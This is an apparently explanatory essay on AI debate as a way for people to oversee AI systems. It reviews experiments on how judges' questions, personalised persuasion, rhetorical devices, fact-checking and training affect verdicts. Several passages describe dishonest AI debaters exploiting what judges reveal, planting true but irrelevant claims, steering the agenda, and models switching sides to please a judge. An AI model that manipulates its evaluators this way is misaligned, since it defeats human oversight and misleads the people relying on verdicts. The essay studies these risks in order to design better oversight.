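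Questions help judges when the consultant is bad at defending wrong answers. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The judges found that asking for a summary of the whole story could lead it to reveal the truth. This is unlikely to last as AI systems improve. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

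They also found that AI judges became more accurate in consultancies when they had more rounds of questions, up to the maximum of six. But consultants became less convincing over those rounds whether they had the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers suspect that asking questions made the judges less inclined to defer to the consultant, which is useful but different from finding the missing evidence. For human judges, it made no significant difference whether they questioned the consultant themselves or read an exchange in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

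A lone adviser, or consultant, can make judges less accurate, particularly those who start out right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their beliefs. It fell only from 61.3% to 59.5% when the consultant agreed with them.

### Jurors who question witnesses

Courts have tried questions on a much larger scale. Jurors in most American trials say nothing until they deliberate, but some courts let them submit written questions for witnesses. The lawyers can object to a question, and the trial judge decides whether to put it to the witness. In a survey from the mid-2000s, 15% of state jury trials and 11% of federal ones allowed juror questions.

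The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod ran two experiments that randomly assigned trials to either allow or forbid questions from jurors. The first, described in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (Heuer and Penrod, 1988), covered 67 civil and criminal trials in Wisconsin. Questions eased jurors' doubts about testimony but did not uncover important issues. The second covered 160 trials in 33 states, and jurors who could ask questions rated themselves better informed than those who could not.

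Looking back on both, Heuer and Penrod (1996) conclude in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* that questions helped jurors understand the facts and issues. They found no prejudicial effect, but also no sign that questions helped uncover the truth.

The evidence is weak both for and against the idea that letting jurors ask questions makes verdicts more accurate. Heuer and Penrod relied on questionnaires that jurors, lawyers and trial judges filled in after the trial, and nobody knew for certain which verdicts were correct. Jurors may also feel better informed without being so. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, for example, became more confident in an AI system's wrong answers after researching them. Jurors also asked so few questions that it would be surprising if the questions had changed many verdicts. The Jury Expert's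 *Juror Questions* (2012) gives averages of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial in these experiments, or less than one an hour.

Later studies mostly confirm that jurors like being able to ask questions and feel that it helps. In a Colorado experiment with 239 criminal trials, jurors who could ask questions were more likely to say that they had enough information to decide correctly. The Seventh Circuit Bar Association's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project Final Report* (2008) describes a test of several jury reforms, including juror questions, in 50 federal cases in the Midwest. According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project* (2008), 83% of jurors said that being able to ask questions improved their understanding of the facts. A smaller share of lawyers, 65%, thought that the questions benefited jurors.

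Critics worry more about neutrality, because a juror who asks questions might form a theory too early and then use the questions to argue for it. In Judicature's *Jurors Asking Questions*, one trial judge reports never having seen a juror ask an argumentative or biased question. Smith, who takes the other side, stresses the defendant's right to an impartial jury and the usual instruction to keep an open mind until deliberations.

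The best evidence on this comes from Arizona, where a court rule gives jurors in civil cases the right to submit questions. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) analysed all 829 questions from 50 civil trials, along with video recordings of the testimony and the juries' private deliberations. Almost half of the questions were attempts at what they call cross-checking, which means comparing pieces of evidence to see whether a witness or an account is believable. With other questions, jurors asked witnesses to clarify something or fill a gap. Few questions seemed meant to prove a point, and the answers did not dominate the deliberations.

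The recordings helped the researchers understand questions that looked odd on paper. For example, one juror asked how tall a certain man was. An expert had used him as a stand-in for the injured person when reconstructing the accident, so his height affected how good the reconstruction was.

This is encouraging for AI debate, because it suggests that ordinary people mostly use questions to find things out. But the jurors knew that the trial judge and the lawyers would read what they wrote, which may have discouraged them from arguing. All 50 trials allowed questions, so the study can't show whether questions changed any verdicts. Asking may also be harder to separate from arguing in a moral dispute. For example, "Wouldn't you want to know, if you were his wife?" is a fair question for the debater who argues for silence, but it is also an argument for telling her.

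### Which questions are worth asking?

Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the judge could speak with debates in which the judge could not. This comparison measures only the combined effect of all the judge's questions. Asking a debater to define "harm" might help while asking for more evidence does nothing, and the average would hide the difference. Their AI questioner also had to ask each debater something after every round, even when it had no useful question. To separate the effects, experimenters could let some judges only ask for definitions, others only follow up on points that a debater has dodged, and others only tell debaters what to discuss next.

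It is also unclear how many questions are enough. Khan and colleagues' human judges could speak only twice. Michael and colleagues' judges could continue for as long as they liked, with a small penalty for doing so, and they often stopped too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts after debates between humans, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. The researchers suggest that the effort of another round may have put judges off more than the penalty did. If so, allowing more questions would not help much, and organisers might have to require an extra round whenever a judge changes sides.

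These experiments also don't establish whether people choose informative questions. The scoring rule from Michael and colleagues' experiment could be used to measure this, at least for the factual parts of a dispute. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that the infection spreads easily within a household. The judge could ask how many wives of infected men caught it in past outbreaks, and expects the answer to move this estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The judge could instead ask how long the doctor has been in practice, but expects that answer to move the estimate only to 65% or 55%.

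A judge with accurate probabilities who asks nothing expects a score of 0.6 × log₂(0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4) ≈ −0.97. Asking about past outbreaks raises the expected score to about −0.68, a gain of 0.30, which is well above the 0.05 penalty for another round. Asking about the doctor's experience gains less than 0.01, so it isn't worth the penalty. Experimenters could have judges write down several possible questions, get all of them answered, and check whether the questions the judges most wanted to ask were the ones that improved their accuracy.

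Accuracy doesn't apply to the purely moral part of the dispute, and questions could make the verdict on it depend more on who is judging. Ana, who is inclined to let doctors tell, might ask mostly about the danger to the wife, while Chloe, who is more cautious, might ask mostly about patients' trust. By the last round, each would be judging a different debate, shaped by her own concerns. But their questions might also clear up misunderstandings that had made them disagree more than their values required.

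Experimenters could find out which effect is larger by having Chloe judge a transcript in which Ana asked the questions, and Ana judge one in which Chloe did. If their verdicts were closer on a shared transcript than when each asked her own questions, letting judges ask questions would be adding to moral idiosyncrasy. Organisers could then still allow questions but have every judge read the same questions and answers before deciding.

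## How can a judge's questions help debaters manipulate?

Suppose the judge in the doctor's case asks whether patients would stop confiding in doctors who reveal secrets. The answer may be useful, but both debaters also learn from the question that this judge worries about trust, and they can adjust their arguments to suit. The judge might also waste limited questions on claims that don't matter, or keep the debate on trust until there is no room for other issues. A debater who wants to mislead the judge can exploit all of this.

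### Fitting the argument to the judge

Michael and colleagues concluded that the dishonest debater had appealed to one of the judge's false intuitions in 29% of the wrong verdicts after debates between humans. That is only about seven debates, and the debaters may have guessed what most people would assume rather than learned it from the judge's comments.

AI debaters respond to information about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each model took. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and asked it which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who favors vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like (p < 0.0001), but rarely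 switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

This shows that the models tried to please the judge, but not that pleasing the judge works. The actual judge was another AI model told to be objective, and it never played the character that the debaters had read about. Also, when the organisers assign the sides, a debater can't switch, so it can only choose which arguments to use.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are swayed by arguments tailored to them. In the study, 900 people each spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how much participants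 agreed with the opponent's side before and after the debate, and compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

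The 81.2% figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of facing GPT-4 rather than a person. A better estimate, from dividing 1.812 by 1.219, is that personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about half, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). On the topics people felt most strongly about, personalised GPT-4 had no significant advantage over a human (+64.2%, p = 0.14), but the confidence interval was wide, running from a disadvantage to a very large advantage.

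A much larger study found that personalisation had a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most of them then talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on average, according to the paper's final version. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

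Other changes had larger effects. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. For open-source models, generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive added 2.32 points. Moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds) did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. This result is a little reassuring for moral debates, where reframing is an obvious way to use what a judge reveals.

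In one of the personalisation methods, the model received the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it. This setup closely resembles a debate with a talkative judge.

The larger study deserves more weight, because its estimate is far more precise and isolates the effect of personalisation. But it may understate what debaters can gain from a judge's questions. The models without personal information could still learn about people from their replies, over conversations that averaged seven turns. The 0.43 points are therefore only the added benefit of knowing about someone in advance. Conversation itself had a larger effect, as talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The model may have been answering each person's particular doubts, which a judge's questions also make possible, or it may just have had room for more facts.

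The results of smaller studies also conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a case in which simulated users responded well to personalised chatbots but real people did not, so tests with AI judges may exaggerate the danger. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A debater who misreads a judge's question might likewise do worse than one who ignores it.

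A judge's stated opinions may reveal more to AI debaters than facts about the judge's life. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine AI models on philosophy questions with known answers. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points when a user stated an opinion, and by 15 when they also had a profile of the user. These models were answering questions rather than debating, but the result suggests that hiding a judge's age and politics would achieve little if the judge's questions revealed their opinion.

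The main defence against tailored arguments is that the opponent reads the same questions. If Chloe, the cautious judge, asks about trust, the debater for silence will dwell on frightened patients who stay away from clinics. The debater for telling can respond that patients keep seeing doctors even where the law requires some infections to be reported. Chloe hears both arguments on her concern, and this kind of tailoring is just good debating. Michael and colleagues add that a question can be ambiguous in ways that only the judge's situation and values can settle, so the debaters may need to learn about both. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

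This defence is weaker when the judge's leaning is a mistake. Suppose Chloe wrongly believes that the infection is always mild. Both debaters can see this from her questions, but knowing it helps only the debater for silence, who can avoid the subject. The other has to use some of a limited word count to correct her, and may not succeed.

Experimenters could measure how much debaters gain from a judge's questions without knowing the right answer. They would show only one debater Chloe's questions from an earlier debate on a similar dilemma, and alternate which side saw them. If the questions didn't help, the informed debater would win about half the time. With 400 debates, a win rate above about 55% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

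### Checking the wrong claim

A judge who can ask only a few questions must choose which claims to examine. A small 2026 experiment suggests that choosing badly can be worse than not checking at all. The judge in this experiment questioned an AI fact-checker rather than the debaters.

The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to another's. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask the fact-checker, another copy of the larger model, whether the description supported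 a particular claim. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows the share of debates the dishonest debater won. Each condition had 318 debates, except the one with twenty checks, which had 39.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | no result |

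With a single check, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 28, which is very unlikely to be chance. The smaller judge's rise with one check could easily be chance, but its rise with two probably isn't. The smaller judge has no result for twenty checks because the text was too long for it.

The perfect score with twenty checks doesn't show that many checks are better than none. A judge that was wrong 5.3% of the time would still get 39 debates in a row right about 12% of the time. The larger judge also did so well without checks that adding them could lower its accuracy far more than raise it. That can't explain the smaller judge's results, because it had plenty of room to improve.

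The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main problems. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

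The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and the confirmation made it trust the rest of that debater's argument. In the doctor's case, a judge might confirm that the debater for silence quoted the medical code correctly, and then believe that debater's false claim that the infection rarely spreads at home.

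The debaters in this experiment did not set these traps on purpose, because they never saw the judge's checks. A debater who knew that the judge had only one check could do more damage by making an impressive claim that was easy to confirm but had little to do with the answer.

However, a judge needs very few checks if the opponent says where to look, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts it all or names one step that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the step does follow, Bob loses.

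For a calculation with s steps, each combining two yes-or-no values into one, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The first log₂(s) bits identify the step Bob named, one more gives Alice's result for that step, and two give its inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits.

If the honest debater could choose the claim to check, the judge would be much less likely to waste the check on something true but irrelevant. But the proof assumes that the check is always correct. If the fact-checker makes mistakes, letting opponents choose might make that problem worse, because a dishonest Bob could search Alice's argument for a true claim that the fact-checker would probably reject, such as one containing the words "without dispute". Some steps in a moral argument also can't be checked this way. A fact-checker can check how easily an infection spreads, but not whether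 the risk to the wife outweighs a promise.

The judge also has to look into the opponent's objection, not just note it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five debater-judge pairings on coding and logic problems. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented on it. They summarised the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it.

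### When the judge sets the agenda

In a moral debate, the judge's questions can also leave important considerations undiscussed. Suppose Chloe would give the following weights to the considerations in the doctor's case if she heard a full debate. Positive numbers count towards telling the wife and negative numbers towards silence.

| Consideration | Chloe's weight |
|---|---|
| Danger to the wife | +25 |
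| Danger to the wife's pregnancy | +15 |
| Patients' trust in doctors | −20 |
| The promise to the husband | −10 |

The total is +10, so Chloe would decide that the doctor may tell. But she can ask only two questions, and both are about trust, which worries her most. The debaters use most of their words to answer her, and the pregnancy never comes up. The total is now −5, so she decides in favor of silence. Her verdict is wrong by her own values, even though she has made no factual mistake and neither debater has lied.

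A debater arguing for silence who noticed this pattern could encourage it. For example, the debater could say that surveys on patients' trust disagree, which would invite Chloe to ask about the surveys.

The debater arguing for telling has a strong incentive to mention the pregnancy without being asked, if the word limit leaves room. Organisers could easily ensure that it does by setting a separate word limit for answers to the judge, which Khan and colleagues did not do.

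Competition between debaters doesn't bring out considerations that neither wants to raise. For example, the doctor might be able to persuade the husband to tell his wife himself within a week. This option would make both assigned answers look less attractive, so both debaters may prefer not to mention it, and it will probably come up only if the judge asks. Banning questions would therefore be a poor way to keep the judge from narrowing the debate.

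Nobody seems to have measured how much judges' questions narrow moral debates.

### Safer ways to ask

Organisers can change how judges ask questions without banning questions. Four options are worth comparing, but experiments so far give only indirect evidence about them.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Main drawback | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put each question to both debaters | The judge presses only one side | Both still learn the judge's concerns | Khan and colleagues' AI questioner addressed both sides, with no one-sided version for comparison |
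| Let the opponent comment on each answer | Misleading answers and irrelevant facts | Longer debates | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debates with and without rebuttals, but without questions from the judge |
| Fix the questions in advance | Tailored arguments and a narrow agenda | No follow-up questions | Apparently none |
| Use a questioner who doesn't vote | Arguments tailored to the judge | The questioner may miss what confuses the judge | Khan and colleagues had an AI model question consultants for human judges |

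The easiest change is to put the same question to both debaters. If the judge asks the debater arguing for silence what the doctor should say when the wife asks whether she is at risk, the debater arguing for telling her should have to answer too. That debater might then have to admit that the husband could stop coming for treatment. This prevents a judge from putting hard questions only to the side they already dislike, but the debaters can still tell from the questions what the judge cares about.

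The most natural protection against misleading answers is to let the opponent comment on each one, since the opponent can point out that a confirmed fact is irrelevant. However, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' performance, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Those judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so comments may matter more when only the debaters can tell whether an answer is misleading.

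The order of the comments also matters. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas, taking turns favoured the second speaker. It would be fairer for both debaters to answer at the same time, and then both comment at the same time.

Fixed questions reveal nothing about the individual judge. In the doctor's case, the organisers could ask every pair of debaters to say who might be harmed, whether anyone could prevent the harm without breaking the confidence, and what would happen if all doctors followed the same rule. Those questions would probably have brought up both the pregnancy and the option of persuading the husband. But a judge couldn't follow up on an evasive answer, and debaters who were asked the same questions in thousands of training debates would learn to give polished replies. The organisers' values would also influence which questions they chose.

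A separate questioner seems the most promising way to keep debaters from tailoring their arguments to the judge, because they learn only what the questioner cares about. If they tailor their arguments to the questioner instead, they may do worse with the judge, as the misdirected donation appeals did with their readers. Judges may not lose much by letting someone else ask the questions, since Khan and colleagues' human judges did about as well when an AI model questioned the consultant for them. But the researchers didn't measure whether the consultants tailored their arguments.

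A questioner may not know what puzzles the judge, so the judge could send the questioner questions privately. The questioner would then reword them neutrally and mix them with others before asking the debaters. American courts do part of this when they pass jurors' written questions through the trial judge. With several judges, the debaters would find it even harder to tell which judge was worried about what.

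## Can judges be trained to judge better?

Training a judge can mean four things. Judges can practise on questions with known answers and find out how they did. Organisers can test many people and keep only the good judges, which may improve the verdicts without improving anyone's judgment. They can also give judges written criteria to follow. If the judge is an AI system, developers can fine-tune it by adjusting its internal settings using examples of verdicts.

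Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that researchers should study judge training without waiting for AI systems that could debate well, using experiments in which people played every role. If most people turned out to be poor judges, developers would learn this early enough to train judges, select better ones or change the rules. Research on forecasting gave them some hope. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by psychologists, some amateurs predicted world events consistently better than their peers, and a short course in probability improved people's forecasts even a year later.

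Researchers have since tried all four kinds of training in some form. But nobody seems to have run the most basic experiment, which is to train a randomly chosen group of debate judges and compare them with an untrained group.

### Practice with feedback

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a lot of feedback. While a judge was choosing probabilities, the screen showed the score each outcome would bring. A judge who was 99% sure, for example, would see about −0.01 for being right and −6.6 for being wrong, a strong warning against claiming near-certainty lightly. After the debate, the judge learned the correct answer and wrote down why the verdict had been right or wrong. The researchers also ranked the judges on a leaderboard and held regular sessions about debates that had gone badly. One piece of advice from these sessions was not to believe a debater just because the debater engaged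 with the judge.

Even with this feedback, the judges were overconfident when nearly certain. After debates between humans, they were right in only 88% of the cases where they had been at least 95% sure. Under the scoring rule, a judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, compared with −0.53 for saying 88%. The difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds.

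The experiment can't show whether feedback helped, because every judge received it. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after an initial training period so that judges wouldn't keep learning during their experiment. Their judges tended to be underconfident after debates. This doesn't show that feedback causes overconfidence, because their judges also couldn't report more than 95% confidence and were judging AI debaters rather than people.

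To give judges feedback on a moral question, somebody has to write an answer key. This was a minor problem even with the short stories. Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and debaters who had read the story rated the two answers as equally defensible about 10% of the time. In the doctor's case, the whole key would be somebody's opinion. If the keyed answer was that the doctor must stay silent, Ana could raise her score by shifting her answers towards silence, but nobody could tell whether she had learned something about ethics or just what the key's writer believed.

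Organisers could limit feedback to the factual parts of moral disputes, such as how easily the infection spreads or whether a debater has quoted the medical code accurately. This might make judges more attentive and better calibrated without pushing them towards anyone's values. However, Irving and Askell asked whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, and there is still little evidence on whether factual practice helps with moral debates.

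### Choosing judges who agree

When Khan and colleagues cut their 30 trained judges to 21, they considered how well the judges explained their verdicts and how much they agreed with one another.

Organisers can identify good judges of factual questions by how often they agree with other judges, even without knowing any of the answers. If two judges are right with probabilities p and q and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose most judges are right 80% of the time. A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with each of them 74% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree with them only 56% of the time.

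When most judges are wrong, selecting judges for agreement favors the worse ones. If the others are right only 40% of the time, a judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with them 42% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time agrees with them 48% of the time. In one detective story used by Liu and colleagues, about a missing briefcase, only 29% of people picked the right suspect, so selecting for agreement on that story would have removed those who did.

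On moral questions, selecting judges for agreement can remove a minority's values even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 20 of 30 judges put promises first, like Chloe, and 10 put preventing harm first, like Ana. Judges in the same group always agree, and the two groups agree on 60% of cases. On average, a judge from the larger group agrees with the other 29 judges 86% of the time, and a judge from the smaller group 72% of the time. If the organisers keep the 21 judges who agree most with the others, they keep all 20 from the larger group and only one from the smaller. Average agreement rises from 82% to 96% and moral idiosyncrasy falls, but only because the organisers have removed most of the judges who think like Ana. The remaining judges are no more careful than before.

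Grading judges on their explanations is safer, though the graders may prefer reasoning that resembles their own. Organisers could instead test whether judges get the facts right and whether they reach the same verdict when they reread a debate months later. They could also ask each judge to summarise the losing side's argument and have that side's supporters grade the summary. Ana and Chloe could both pass all these tests.

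### Does experience help judges resist rhetoric?

Liu and colleagues studied this in October 2026, but they measured people's existing experience and didn't give anyone much training. They used four detective stories with no serious crimes. In each debate, two AI debaters who knew the story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each debater set the scene, made an argument and gave a rebuttal.

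The researchers generated one plain debate per story. They then had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four rhetorical devices. The rewritten side was sometimes the debater accusing the guilty suspect and sometimes the other debater. They made two versions for each combination of story, device and side, which gave 64 rewritten debates, or 68 including the plain ones. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a suspect.

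| Device | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater, in percentage points | 95% interval | Readers who identified the debater and the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Builds the later argument around the facts stated first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 8% |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 8% |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal language that adds nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 8% |
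| Wordiness | Makes the same case at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 21% |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 11% |

The combined effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). No single device had a significant effect, but fewer than 80 people read debates with each one, so the experiment can't show which devices work best.

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the first speaker's win rate when using a device (66.9%) and when the opponent used one (49.7%). In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of the time, so the devices may have helped only second speakers. But that comparison is uncertain because only 72 people read a plain debate.

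Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the side with the device and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The debates were also difficult. People chose the right suspect only about 52% of the time overall, and judges who are close to guessing may be easier to sway.

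Experience in judging or taking part in debates did not reliably protect participants against the devices, and neither did familiarity with detective stories or with the particular device. For each extra point of familiarity with the device on a seven-point scale, the odds of siding with the debater who used it stayed the same (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). Participants rated their own experience, and these ratings may be a poor measure of their skill. The result is a good reason not to rely on experienced judges, but a weaker argument against training. All participants had also completed a short practice debate with feedback on how to compare the evidence, and the devices still worked on them as a group.

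People who correctly identified which debater had used a rhetorical device sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This may be weak evidence for teaching judges to spot rhetoric, because the researchers asked about rhetoric only after the verdict, and people who had already decided against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. People who identified the right debater were also no better at finding the culprit. Even in the plain debates, where there was no bias, 49% of people reported noticing some, compared with 55% in the rewritten ones. Warning judges about rhetoric might therefore just make them suspicious of everyone.

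The researchers also analysed 242 written explanations to see whether some kinds of reasoning protected judges. Judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using a device 69% of the time, and those who relied on who had the opportunity did so 67% of the time. Only two of the eight judges who pointed to contradictions sided with that debater, but eight people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

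People who cited physical evidence found the culprit in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this advantage came from the story about a stolen necklace, in which high-heel marks in a carpet identified the thief. A judge of the doctor's case can similarly look for medical evidence, but no physical evidence will settle what the doctor owes the wife.

The same method could test whether moral verdicts are stable. Researchers could add jargon to the argument for silence in some copies of the doctor's debate and to the argument for telling in others, then check whether judges favored the argument with the jargon.

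### Written criteria

The 2018 debate proposal included a rule that judges should vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped it because honest debaters make mistakes and it isn't always clear who has lied. Their judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. In 8% of the wrong verdicts after debates between humans, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the debater with the right answer. A strict rule against lying would have required those verdicts.

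Judges may also fail to follow the criteria. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only quotations that software had checked against the story, but the judges sometimes believed unchecked ones.

Criteria can also miss the problems they are meant to catch. Before Liu and colleagues showed debates to people, an AI judge scored them using criteria adapted from a school debating competition. The researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30. Debates with deliberately planted fallacies still passed, even though the criteria included the quality of evidence and argument.

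Criteria seem to make AI judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested AI judges without an answer key. For each of 650 questions, the judges compared six answers in pairs, making 15 pairs per question. The study counted how often a judge changed its preference when the order of a pair was swapped, and how many preferences would have to change to make the whole set logically consistent. For example, a judge has no coherent ranking if it prefers telling the wife now to staying silent, staying silent to giving the husband a week to tell her, and giving him a week to telling her now.

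Feng and colleagues found that when the answers were of similar quality, even the best judges they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of cases. They think the models were applying different standards to different pairs. Asking a model to write its own criteria first reduced order-related inconsistency by 16.1% and logical inconsistency by 11.0%. On the harder comparisons, people also changed their preference in about a third of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

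These tests compared general answers rather than debates, but researchers could measure consistency on moral disputes in the same way.

Whether criteria reduce moral idiosyncrasy depends on their content. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to objections before they decide. They cite research in which similar checklists made decisions vary less between courtroom judges, but they haven't tested the idea on debates. Ana and Chloe could both use such a checklist and still disagree about the doctor. A criterion such as "a promise outweighs any risk that isn't life-threatening" would make their verdicts more alike, but only because its author had already decided most of the case.

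As a compromise, each judge could write their own criteria before reading any debates. Ben, who lets the doctor warn the wife about an infection but not the sister about a hereditary disease, would then have to say what makes the cases different. He might have a good reason, or he might discover he had been reacting to the word "infection". His criteria would make his verdicts more consistent without replacing his values with someone else's.

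### Fine-tuning AI judges

Developers can change an AI judge much more directly than a human one, but they have to decide what it should learn to imitate. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a fairly weak model even at the time, on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates. The model became more accurate when trained to give only the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning as well. The researchers suspect that copying people's reasoning kept the model from learning to reason effectively on its own.

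In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human verdicts instead of correct answers. The verdicts came from the debates and consultancies in the two earlier experiments. The researchers needed a judge with reliable probabilities because they planned to use them to reward debaters. The standard GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy.

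Newer models start out as better judges, but fine-tuning seems to improve more than accuracy. Feng and colleagues also tested six specialised AI judges and found that fine-tuning had made most of them more consistent in their verdicts.

The approach of Arnesen and colleagues is more useful for moral disputes because it can work without an answer key. Developers could collect verdicts on many dilemmas from a varied pool of people and train an AI judge to predict them. The AI judge would be calibrated if, when it gave a 60% probability to telling the wife, about 60% of the pool reached that verdict after reading the same debate. Ana's and Chloe's values would both count, regardless of which of them was judging.

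But the AI judge would learn the pool's mistakes along with its values. If long-windedness sways most people, an AI judge that predicts people's verdicts well will favor long-winded debaters too. Developers could reduce this bias by collecting verdicts on several versions of each debate, varying which side uses devices such as long-windedness, and training the AI judge on the average verdict.

Michael and colleagues also warn that an AI judge might learn to predict the right verdict from its own knowledge instead of from the debate. On a moral question, it might learn that people usually favor warning the wife, and then ignore the arguments. Developers could check for this by deleting the debaters' speeches and testing whether the AI judge predicts people's verdicts just as well from the question alone.

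### Testing whether training works

To find out whether training helps human judges, researchers could randomly assign people to practise on factual debates with feedback, to use a checklist, or to receive no training. Everyone would then judge new debates with rhetorical devices on either side. Going by the precision of Liu and colleagues' estimate, researchers would need roughly 2,000 verdicts per group to reliably detect a halving of the 8.6-point shift. Each person could judge several debates, so a few hundred people per group might be enough.

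The same people should also judge some moral debates twice, months apart. Good training would make Ana's two verdicts on the doctor's case more alike without moving her closer to Chloe. If everyone who took the training moved towards silence, the organisers should check whether the practice material taught them medical facts or just its author's opinion.

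## What should judges and debaters not know?

Keeping information from judges (blinding) is often simpler than training them to react to it differently. If Ana never learns that a company she admires built the debater arguing for silence, she doesn't have to practise ignoring that fact.

Some papers call a judge "blind" if the judge can't see the text that the debaters are quoting, as in the short-story experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges this way on some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Hiding the text is meant to make the judge weaker than the debaters, whereas the blinding discussed here is meant to make verdicts fairer.

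| What organisers can hide | From whom | What they hope to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters' identity and reputation | Judges | Favoring a famous, familiar or related debater |
| The speaking order | Judges | Favoring whoever comes first or last |
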